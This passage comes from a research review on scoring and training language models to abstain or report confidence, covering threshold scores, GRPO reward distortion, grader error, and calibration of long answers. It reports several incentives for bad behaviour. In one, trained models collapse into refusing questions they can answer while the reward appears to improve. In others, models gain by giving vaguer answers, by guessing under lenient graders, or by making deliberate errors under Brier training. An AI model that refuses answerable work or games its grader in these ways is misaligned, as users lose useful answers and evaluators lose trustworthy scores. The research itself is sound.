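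Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success by choosing among only five penalties, from 0 to 10. Their model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest stated penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better. Moon's fine-tuning experiments, which used example replies instead of rewards, also gave mixed results.

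The most careful test of this approach is in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, published in October 2026. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B in four ways on 504 TriviaQA questions and repeated each run three times. They tested all the models at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not among the training thresholds. The scores here are on the divided scale, where always abstaining earns zero:

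| Method | Coverage | Share of answers that were wrong | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Four trained versions | 27.5% to 46.3% | 22.1% to 31.0% | −0.027 to 0.009 |
| Original model, adjusted P(True) as a filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Original model, separately trained judge | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

Training made the model much more cautious than the prompt alone did, but none of the four versions matched the filter, which required no change to the model. The differences between the four versions were too inconsistent across runs to show which training method was best. The judge also trained faster, taking about 40 minutes per run compared with two hours, though it used more questions and a different method.

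Two of the versions had the same thresholds in their training prompts, but the reward used the stated threshold for only one of them and a fixed threshold of 0.75 for the other. When the stated threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage fell by 2.0 points with the matching reward and 2.2 points with the fixed one. The small response to the threshold therefore doesn't seem to have come from the reward.

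### How the threshold drops out of the reward

The October study gives a partial explanation. Current training methods usually generate a group of replies to each question and compare each reply's reward with the others. On the divided scale, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one earns −t. If a group has eight replies and all are answers, raising t by 0.2 lowers every reward by 0.2, so the differences between them stay the same. The model learns about the threshold only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

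Some methods lose even more information. The standard form of GRPO, a popular training method, also divides each difference by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose seven of the eight replies abstain and one is wrong, with a penalty of L. The mean reward is −L/8 and the standard deviation is L√7/8, so the wrong answer's adjusted reward is

(−L + L/8) ÷ (L√7/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65.

A single right answer among seven abstentions has an adjusted reward of +2.65, and a single wrong answer among seven abstentions has −2.65, whatever the penalty. Right and wrong answers therefore count equally in such groups, as if the penalty were 1 and the threshold 0.5.

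*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for the case where answers have become rare. With a penalty of 4.5, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.82, the model learns to answer questions when its chance of being correct is between 0.5 and 0.82, although those answers lose points on average. Wu and colleagues used GRPO when they put the threshold in the prompt, so this effect may have contributed to their poor result. They attribute that result to noise from constantly changing thresholds during training. The October study and Mohamadi and colleagues both used a version of GRPO without the division.

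A penalty of 1 avoids the distortion, because the adjusted penalty equals the intended one. The drawback, as *TIAR* (2026) notes, is that rewards of 1, 0 and −1 fix the threshold at 0.5 however hard the questions are.

### Collapse into always abstaining

Training on a threshold score can also teach a model to abstain on everything. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiment with logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle. The model trained with a penalty of 10 came close, abstaining on 97% of the easier puzzles about 80 steps into training, but this had fallen to 10% by step 300.

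*KARL* (2026) describes how the collapse happens with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining has the higher reward in these groups, so the model abstains more. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group. The model can get stuck abstaining before it has learned to answer correctly.

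Che and colleagues explain why the model also stops answering questions it can already answer. Let P be the probability that the model answers instead of abstaining. The push that training gives towards answering is proportional to

P(1 − P) × [(1 + L)p − L].

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −4.5 and abstaining scores 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score for answering is p − 4.5(1 − p), which is positive when p is above the threshold of about 0.82. At p = 0.95 it is 0.725, so the model should learn to answer. But the gradient on the logit for answering is this expected score multiplied by P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model answers. The gradient is 0.18 when P is 0.5 and only 0.0007 when P is 0.001, so a model that has almost stopped answering gets almost no training signal to start again.

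The model gets into this position because the same internal signal helps decide whether to answer many different questions. If answering everything would lose points on average, training on the hard questions lowers that signal, and the model starts declining easy questions as well. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should prevent this, but Che and colleagues show that the penalty's pull contains the same factor, P(1 − P), so it fades at the same time as the reward's pull. The average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so a developer watching it would think training was going well.

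In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions chosen so that answering all of them would lose points, then tested it on 500 other questions that it could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these 500 questions fell from 1.000 to below 0.01, although the model still got 94% to 97% of them right when forced to answer. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard training questions, the median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the drop.

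A single run on Qwen2.5-7B collapsed just as quickly and stayed that way for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered and was answering most of the 500 questions again by the end. Both models had to start each reply with one of two fixed words, one for answering and one for refusing. Models that refuse in their own words might behave differently.

A model can recover from collapse even when answering every question would lose points on its training mixture. Mohamadi and colleagues' model trained without a penalty scored 0.84 per logic puzzle when graded with no penalty and −2.36 when graded with a penalty of 20, which implies about −0.76 with a penalty of 10. Answering every puzzle would therefore have lost points at a penalty of 10, but the model trained with that penalty recovered.

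Che and colleagues recommend leaving abstention out of training. The model answers every question and gives a confidence, and the reward combines correctness with the Brier score. The developer applies the threshold only when the model is in use. With this method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached a coverage of 98% and a Brier score of 0.05. For both models, a simple classifier estimated confidence from the model's internal activations, so the experiment didn't test whether the models could state their confidence in words.

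They gave correctness twice the weight of the Brier score. With equal weights, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence gets no immediate reward for improving, because a right answer at that confidence scores no higher than a wrong one. Damani and colleagues used equal weights without any sign of collapse, so the extra weight may be needed only when a model starts with very low accuracy.

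### Comparing the two kinds of training

Two of these studies compared the methods directly, and each found its own method better. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, the same as with correctness plus Brier, but its calibration error was 0.31 instead of 0.03 and its AUROC was 0.61 instead of 0.69. The test gives confidence training an advantage, because the model trained to abstain had learned only to judge whether its chance of being right was above 0.5. They also suggest that rewarding abstention can stop a model from attempting hard questions, and so from getting better at them.

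Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to state its confidence, using a reward like Damani and colleagues', and then applied a threshold to that confidence to decide when the model should answer. On MATH, it did as well as the model trained without a penalty when errors carried no penalty. At every other penalty, the models trained for that penalty scored higher, and their lead was largest at high penalties. High penalties require stated confidence to be accurate near the top of the scale, where the Brier score hardly distinguishes between 95% and 99%. In Moon's single comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, at a threshold of 0.75, the two kinds of training led to about the same score.

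For a product with one known penalty, training on that penalty is reasonable, provided the model gets enough training questions right to avoid collapse. The developer should track coverage on questions the model can already answer, because the average reward can rise while coverage falls to zero. For a model that serves users with different thresholds, training it to state its confidence has worked better than training it to read the threshold. The largest model in these training experiments had 14 billion parameters, and most had between 1.5 and 8 billion. Larger models follow instructions better and might learn to use a stated threshold where these models failed, but training them on the Brier score alone would give them the same incentive to make deliberate errors.

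## Which score suits free-text answers

On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can ask for a probability for every option and grade the whole set. Suppose two models give option A a 60% chance, and the right answer is B. The first model gives its other 40% to B, and the second gives it to C. Brier's original score adds up the squared errors for all the options, which gives 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 for the first model and 0.36 + 1 + 0.16 = 1.52 for the second. An evaluator who graded only the 60% on A would give both models 0.36.

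Free-text questions have no fixed list of options, and Damani and colleagues call it generally impractical to enumerate and score every possible answer. This doesn't affect the threshold score, which uses only the answer the model gave, but it means a proper scoring rule can no longer measure anything about the alternatives.

### A bet on the grader's mark

The probability of a piece of text is a poor estimate of the probability that it is right, because one fact can be worded in many ways. A model that is certain a bridge opened in 1883 might write "1883", "in 1883" or "It opened in 1883", each a third of the time. Its reply then has a probability of about 0.33, although it is almost certainly right. For models that reason before answering, the probability can instead be too high. Damani and colleagues found that these models usually reach an answer while reasoning, so the words of the final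 answer get a very high probability even if the answer is wrong.

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best confidence to state is the probability that the grader will mark the answer correct, which can differ from the probability that the answer is true. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues marked an answer correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly. If an answer was almost certainly true but probably worded differently from the reference, a model would have scored better by stating a lower confidence.

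### Scoring several candidate answers

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) tried to recover part of what free text loses by training Qwen3-8B to give three different answers, each with its own confidence. Their score is the average of the three Brier scores. If a model suggests tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30, and only tuberculosis is right, the score is (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.18. In training they also gave a point for each right answer, so the model gains nothing by padding the list with hopeless answers at 0%.

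This worked well for medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses. The calibration error for the first answer was 0.01, against 0.16 for a model trained to give three answers without the Brier term. It worked less well on HotpotQA questions with missing evidence, where only one answer is right. The first answer's calibration error was 0.31, against 0.13 for a model trained to give a single answer and confidence. The right answer was among the model's three only about 27% of the time, so it should have left most of the probability for "none of these", but Puri and colleagues found that it tended to make its three confidences add up to 1.

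A model's confidences can also be checked without knowing the right answer. If only one answer can be right, the confidences for different answers shouldn't add up to more than 1. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and found that the sums stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA, which the model had trained on, but went above 1 on other question sets.

### Grouping answers by meaning

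In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ask a model each question 50 times, have a second model group the replies by meaning, and use the share of replies in the largest group as the confidence. Replies that differ only in wording, such as "1883" and "It opened in 1883", then count as the same answer.

The largest group's share is biased upwards, because chance helps decide which group is largest. If a model gives two answers equally often, the more common one in a sample of ten will have an average share of 62%, when it should be 50%. Wang and colleagues therefore pick the answer using half of the replies and measure its share in the other half. These are their results on SimpleQA:

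| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error: stated confidence | Calibration error: agreement in the second half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4.20 | 23% | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Across three question sets, agreement had the lowest calibration error in 12 of 15 comparisons. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to stated confidence, because the researchers counted a reply with no readable confidence as 100% confident. Agreement's errors are still large, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Claude Opus 4.6 gave its most common answer in about 84% of replies, but that answer was right only 48% of the time.

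Agreement between replies can also be too low when a question has many correct answers. Asked to name a French novelist, a model might give ten different names in ten replies, all of them right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* makes this point and adds up the confidence of every group above a cut-off.

The total in this 2026 paper describes the model's confidence on the question as a whole, so it can't replace a confidence in one answer.

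### When the grader is wrong

Let α be the share of right answers that the grader marks wrong, and β the share of wrong answers that it marks right. An answer with probability p of being correct then passes with probability

q = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β.

Suppose the grader wrongly rejects 5% of right answers and never accepts a wrong one. An answer with p = 0.93 then passes 0.93 × 0.95 = 88% of the time. At a threshold of 0.9, the model should give this answer, because with correct grading its expected score is +0.30 on the scale with a penalty for errors. With this grader, its expected score is −0.17, so the model scores higher by abstaining.

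In general, answering pays when p is above (t − β)/(1 − α − β) instead of t. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) provides a realistic case. Its model grader and human raters both marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The humans accepted 72% of the answers, and the grader rejected 15% of those. It accepted about 3% of the answers that the humans rejected. This table shows how sure a model needs to be before answering pays:

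| Threshold t | α = 5%, β = 0 | α = 15%, β = 3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | never pays |

The legal grader accepts only 85% of the answers a model is certain of, so at a threshold of 0.9 the model should decline every question. A threshold t is usable only if α, the rate at which the grader rejects correct answers, is well below 1 − t.

A small grader error rate can erase a good result. At t = 0.9, a model that gives 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones scores 95 − 45 = 50 points. If the grader wrongly rejects 5 of the right answers, the score is 90 − 90 = 0, the same as for declining all 100 questions.

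Grader error also distorts proper scoring rules, especially the log score. A right answer given at 99% confidence should get a log penalty of 0.01, but it gets 4.6 if the grader marks it wrong. Suppose a model states 99% for all its answers and 99% of them are right. If the grader wrongly rejects 5% of the right ones, the mean Brier score rises from 0.010 to 0.058 and the mean log score from 0.056 to 0.28. Always stating 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69, so grader error adds about a fifth of that baseline to the Brier score and a third to the log score.

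An evaluator can also correct stated probabilities for the grader's error. With α = 5% and β = 0, a model that is certain of its answer does best by stating 95%. An evaluator who has measured the grader's error can divide by 0.95 to recover the true probability, or apply a cut-off of 0.855 if the user wants 0.9. This correction isn't possible when the model abstains, because the evaluator has no answer to recover.

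### Grader errors that favour low confidence

This correction assumes that the grader is equally likely to reject any right answer. In practice, the grader's mistakes cluster on certain kinds of answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows how this clustering can mislead an evaluator who uses the Brier score.

A pilot study collected short answers from two models, adjusted their stated confidences to fit marks from exact matching, and kept the version with the best Brier score under those marks. On 141 test answers, exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The chosen confidences had a Brier score 0.239 better than the models' original ones under exact matching, but 0.103 worse under human marks.

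For example, exact matching marked one correct answer wrong. Its original confidence was 1.00 and its adjusted confidence was 0.72. When the answer is marked correct, the Brier scores are 0 and 0.078, so the original confidence is better. When it is marked wrong, they are 1 and 0.518, so the adjusted confidence appears much better. The marking error shifts the difference between the scores by 0.56, twice the gap between the two confidences. Every wrongly rejected answer favours the lower confidence in this way, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

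The choice also affects abstention. At a cut-off of 0.8, the adjusted confidences would have withheld 57 more right answers per 100 questions and only 8 more wrong ones. When Feng and colleagues repeated the study with new questions, the adjusted confidences were worse by only 0.017, which could be due to chance. The size of the effect is uncertain, but exact matching is clearly a poor way to grade free text.

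### How accurate model graders are

Model graders do much better than exact matching, though their measured accuracy depends on what the human checkers were asked to do. Agreement is very high when people compare each reply with the same reference answer the grader sees. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) measured agreement on 400 short answers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.97 and 0.93 between the grader and each of two annotators, and 0.95 between the annotators. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found 98% to 100% agreement between its grader and a human annotator. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), two graders built on different frontier models agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 replies.

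These results don't show whether the reference answers are right or complete. Feng and colleagues had annotators look up the facts themselves, without seeing the references. Judged by the annotators' findings, three model graders that relied on references withheld 16% to 20% of the credit that right answers deserved, and gave wrong answers 3% to 7% of full credit. About 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in the dataset were correct.

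Another grader also uses a short note from Wikipedia, written without seeing the answer. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the grading model, it withheld 8% of the credit due to right answers and gave wrong answers 7% credit. With GPT-6.1 Terra, its average error was no lower than that of the simpler graders.

Longer answers are harder to grade. *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, found that its grader agreed with two human reviewers on 89.5% and 87.0% of the marks, while the reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5%. Most of the grader's errors were lenient, which encourages guessing. If a grader rejects no correct answers (α = 0) but accepts 10% of wrong ones (β = 10%), then at a threshold of 0.75, answering raises the expected score whenever p is above 0.72.

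### Vague answers

A model can raise its chance of being right by saying less. Suppose it is 60% sure that a bridge opened in 1883 and 99% sure that it opened in the nineteenth century. If the grader accepts both answers when they are true, the vague one wins under both kinds of score:

| Answer | p | Expected threshold score, t = 0.75 | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "1883" | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.240 |
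| "In the nineteenth century" | 0.99 | +0.96 | 0.010 |

Adding a point for correctness doesn't help, because a vague answer is also more likely than a precise one to earn that point. The evaluator has to say how precise an answer must be, preferably in the question.

Graders differ in how they treat answers that are true but imprecise or incomplete. The legal grader in *Beyond Case Law* sometimes rejected true but underspecified answers that human raters would have accepted. Feng and colleagues' grader gives 0.85 to an answer that is less precise than the reference if its Wikipedia note doesn't settle the matter. For questions with several right answers, the grader in *Why Don't You Know?* accepts a reply that names only one of them. Under that rule, a model asked for a country's five neighbours would do best to name only the one it is surest of. If it is 95% sure of each, and the chances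 are independent, it has only a 77% chance of getting all five right.

Partial credit reduces the reward for vagueness but makes the confidence harder to interpret. If marks can fall between 0 and 1, the best confidence to report under the Brier score is the expected mark, and under a threshold score answering scores better than abstaining on average when the expected mark is above t. A confidence of 0.85 could then mean an 85% chance that a precise answer is right or near certainty that a vague one will get a mark of 0.85, and the difference matters to a user who needs the exact year.

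A vague answer can still help the user. Someone who wants to know whether a bridge is older than a railway may only need the century the bridge was built in, and would learn nothing from "I don't know".

### Hedged answers

"I think it was 1883, but I'm not sure" gives an answer and expresses doubt about it. A threshold score has no category for such a response, so the grader must count it as either an answer or an abstention. If 1883 is wrong and t = 0.9, the response scores −9 as an answer and 0 as an abstention. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are deliberately simple and would like evaluations to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

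The grader has to decide whether a hedged guess counts as an answer or an abstention before checking whether it is right. If the grader counted correct hedged guesses as answers and wrong ones as abstentions, a hedged guess could earn a point but never lose one, and the model would have the same incentive to guess as under accuracy grading.

The rule for deciding which replies count as abstentions can change a result substantially. Moon found many abstentions that models never declared, and scored the final OLMo 3 in two ways at t = 0.75. One method used the grader's reading of the whole reply, and the other looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. The scores differed by 0.309 points per question. The two methods also graded answers differently, but the coding of abstentions alone accounted for 0.273 points of the gap.

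A proper scoring rule needs a number, so the evaluator has to convert a hedge such as "I think" into a probability. Misreading the hedge usually affects the score less than it would under threshold scoring. Suppose the model's answer has a 0.5 chance of being right and the evaluator reads the hedge as 0.7. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, rises by 0.2² = 0.04. If an evaluator using a threshold of 0.9 counts the same reply as an answer, the model scores an average of 0.4 points less than if it had abstained, even on the divided scale, where scores stay between −1 and 1.

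Some methods discard the hedge. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) groups answers by meaning, using a prompt that treats "Jupiter" and "I think it's Jupiter" as the same answer. This is sensible for measuring agreement, but an evaluator who used only the groups would lose the hedge that the user sees. The simplest solution is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number alongside its answer, and grade that number.

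### Long answers

If a biography contains 20 factual claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole text has only a 36% chance of being free of errors. At a threshold of 0.5, a model graded on the whole text should decline to write it, although on average 19 of the 20 claims would be right. Reporting 36% confidence in the whole text would be accurate but wouldn't tell the reader which claims to check.

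Researchers therefore split long answers into separate claims and grade each one. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to list its claims with a confidence for each, and checked the claims against search results. In the last stage of training, each claim scored 1 − ε if it was right and −ε if it was wrong, with ε set to 0.6. They describe ε as a penalty that discourages the model from making too many claims. The reward is also exactly a threshold score on the divided scale with t = 0.6, because leaving out a claim scores 0 and including one has a positive expected score when p is above 0.6.

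The Brier score alone never rewards adding a claim, and its average is best when the model writes only what it is sure of. A reward that sums correctness plus the Brier score over all claims gives each claim p² on average, where p is the claim's chance of being right, so even a claim with a 10% chance raises the total. An evaluator who grades long answers by confidence alone therefore has no good way to decide which claims to include.

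### Training confidence claim by claim

Liu and Wang first tried to train accuracy and confidence together by adding a Brier term for each claim. The model became overconfident, with about 95% of its confidences above 0.9. They give two reasons. Most claims were right as training went on, so high confidence nearly always scored well. The training method also compared whole answers containing different claims, so differences in accuracy masked differences in calibration.

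Another problem was that the reward included a constant of 1 for each claim, so with ε at 0.6, even a false claim given 0% confidence earned 0.4 points. The experiment is therefore not a clean test of whether joint training can work.

They had more success with separate stages. To train confidence, they showed the model pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidences, and taught it to prefer the better calibrated one. These are the results on FactBench, a set of requests that call for long factual answers:

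| Training | Claims right | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before either method | 78.1% | 0.605 | 0.157 | 0.200 |
| Joint, best version by AUROC | 83.9% | 0.621 | 0.143 | 0.188 |
| Separate stages | 84.4% | 0.667 | 0.136 | 0.195 |

The separate stages improved discrimination, but the joint version had a slightly better Brier score. Neither Brier score was good. Because 84.4% of claims were right, stating 84.4% confidence for every claim would have given a score of 0.132.

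Wu and colleagues trained claim-level confidence by grading only the final answer to each mathematics problem. They combined the confidences for the steps into one number and applied the correctness-plus-Brier reward to it. One version multiplied the confidences. Ten steps at 80% each then give 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%, which may be accurate for a solution that is probably wrong, even though 80% is far too high for its faulty steps. Another version used the lowest confidence, so the model could reach 11% only by giving at least one step 11%.

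GPT-5 then judged the individual steps on BeyondAIME. The last column shows the Brier score for always stating the model's own share of right claims:

| Model | Claims right | AUROC | Brier score | Constant confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 55.8% | 0.617 | 0.419 | 0.247 |
| Trained on the product | 49.7% | 0.741 | 0.305 | 0.250 |
| Trained on the minimum | 53.7% | 0.788 | 0.251 | 0.249 |
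| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1% | 0.719 | 0.104 | 0.097 |

Training on the minimum gave the best discrimination, better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but none of these models beat a constant confidence on the Brier score. Their confidences can help a reader decide which steps to check first, but a stated 80% isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that a step is correct.

### Removing doubtful claims

Deleting a claim can break the text around it. If a biography reads "She moved to Vienna in 1904. There she met her husband", removing the first sentence leaves "there" with nothing to refer to. In a mathematical solution, later steps may depend on the deleted one, so Wu and colleagues keep the whole solution and highlight the steps whose confidence is below the user's threshold.

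Liu and Wang instead remove claims below a cut-off and have the model write a new answer from the rest, with the confidence printed beside each claim. The new answer reads better, but rewriting can add or change claims, so an evaluator should grade the final text as well as the list of claims.

For readers who ignore the highlighting, the evaluator should count a highlighted false claim as an error.

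### Choosing a score by type of answer

The table assumes that users can see and use a stated confidence. If they see only the text, a threshold score is also the better choice for short facts, provided the grader's error rate is well below 1 − t.

| Type of answer | Score that fits | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | Brier score over all the options | The evaluator can list every option and mark it without error, so the score can include the probabilities of the alternatives. |
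| Short fact | Brier score for the chance of a correct mark, reported with accuracy | A few grading errors shift the score slightly, but at a high threshold they can make abstaining the best reply to every question. |
| Hedged reply | Brier score on a number requested with the answer | A threshold score has to treat the hedge as a full answer or as none. |
| Long answer | Threshold score for each claim, plus a Brier score for the confidences | The threshold score determines which claims are worth including, and the Brier score checks the confidences that tell readers which of them to verify. |
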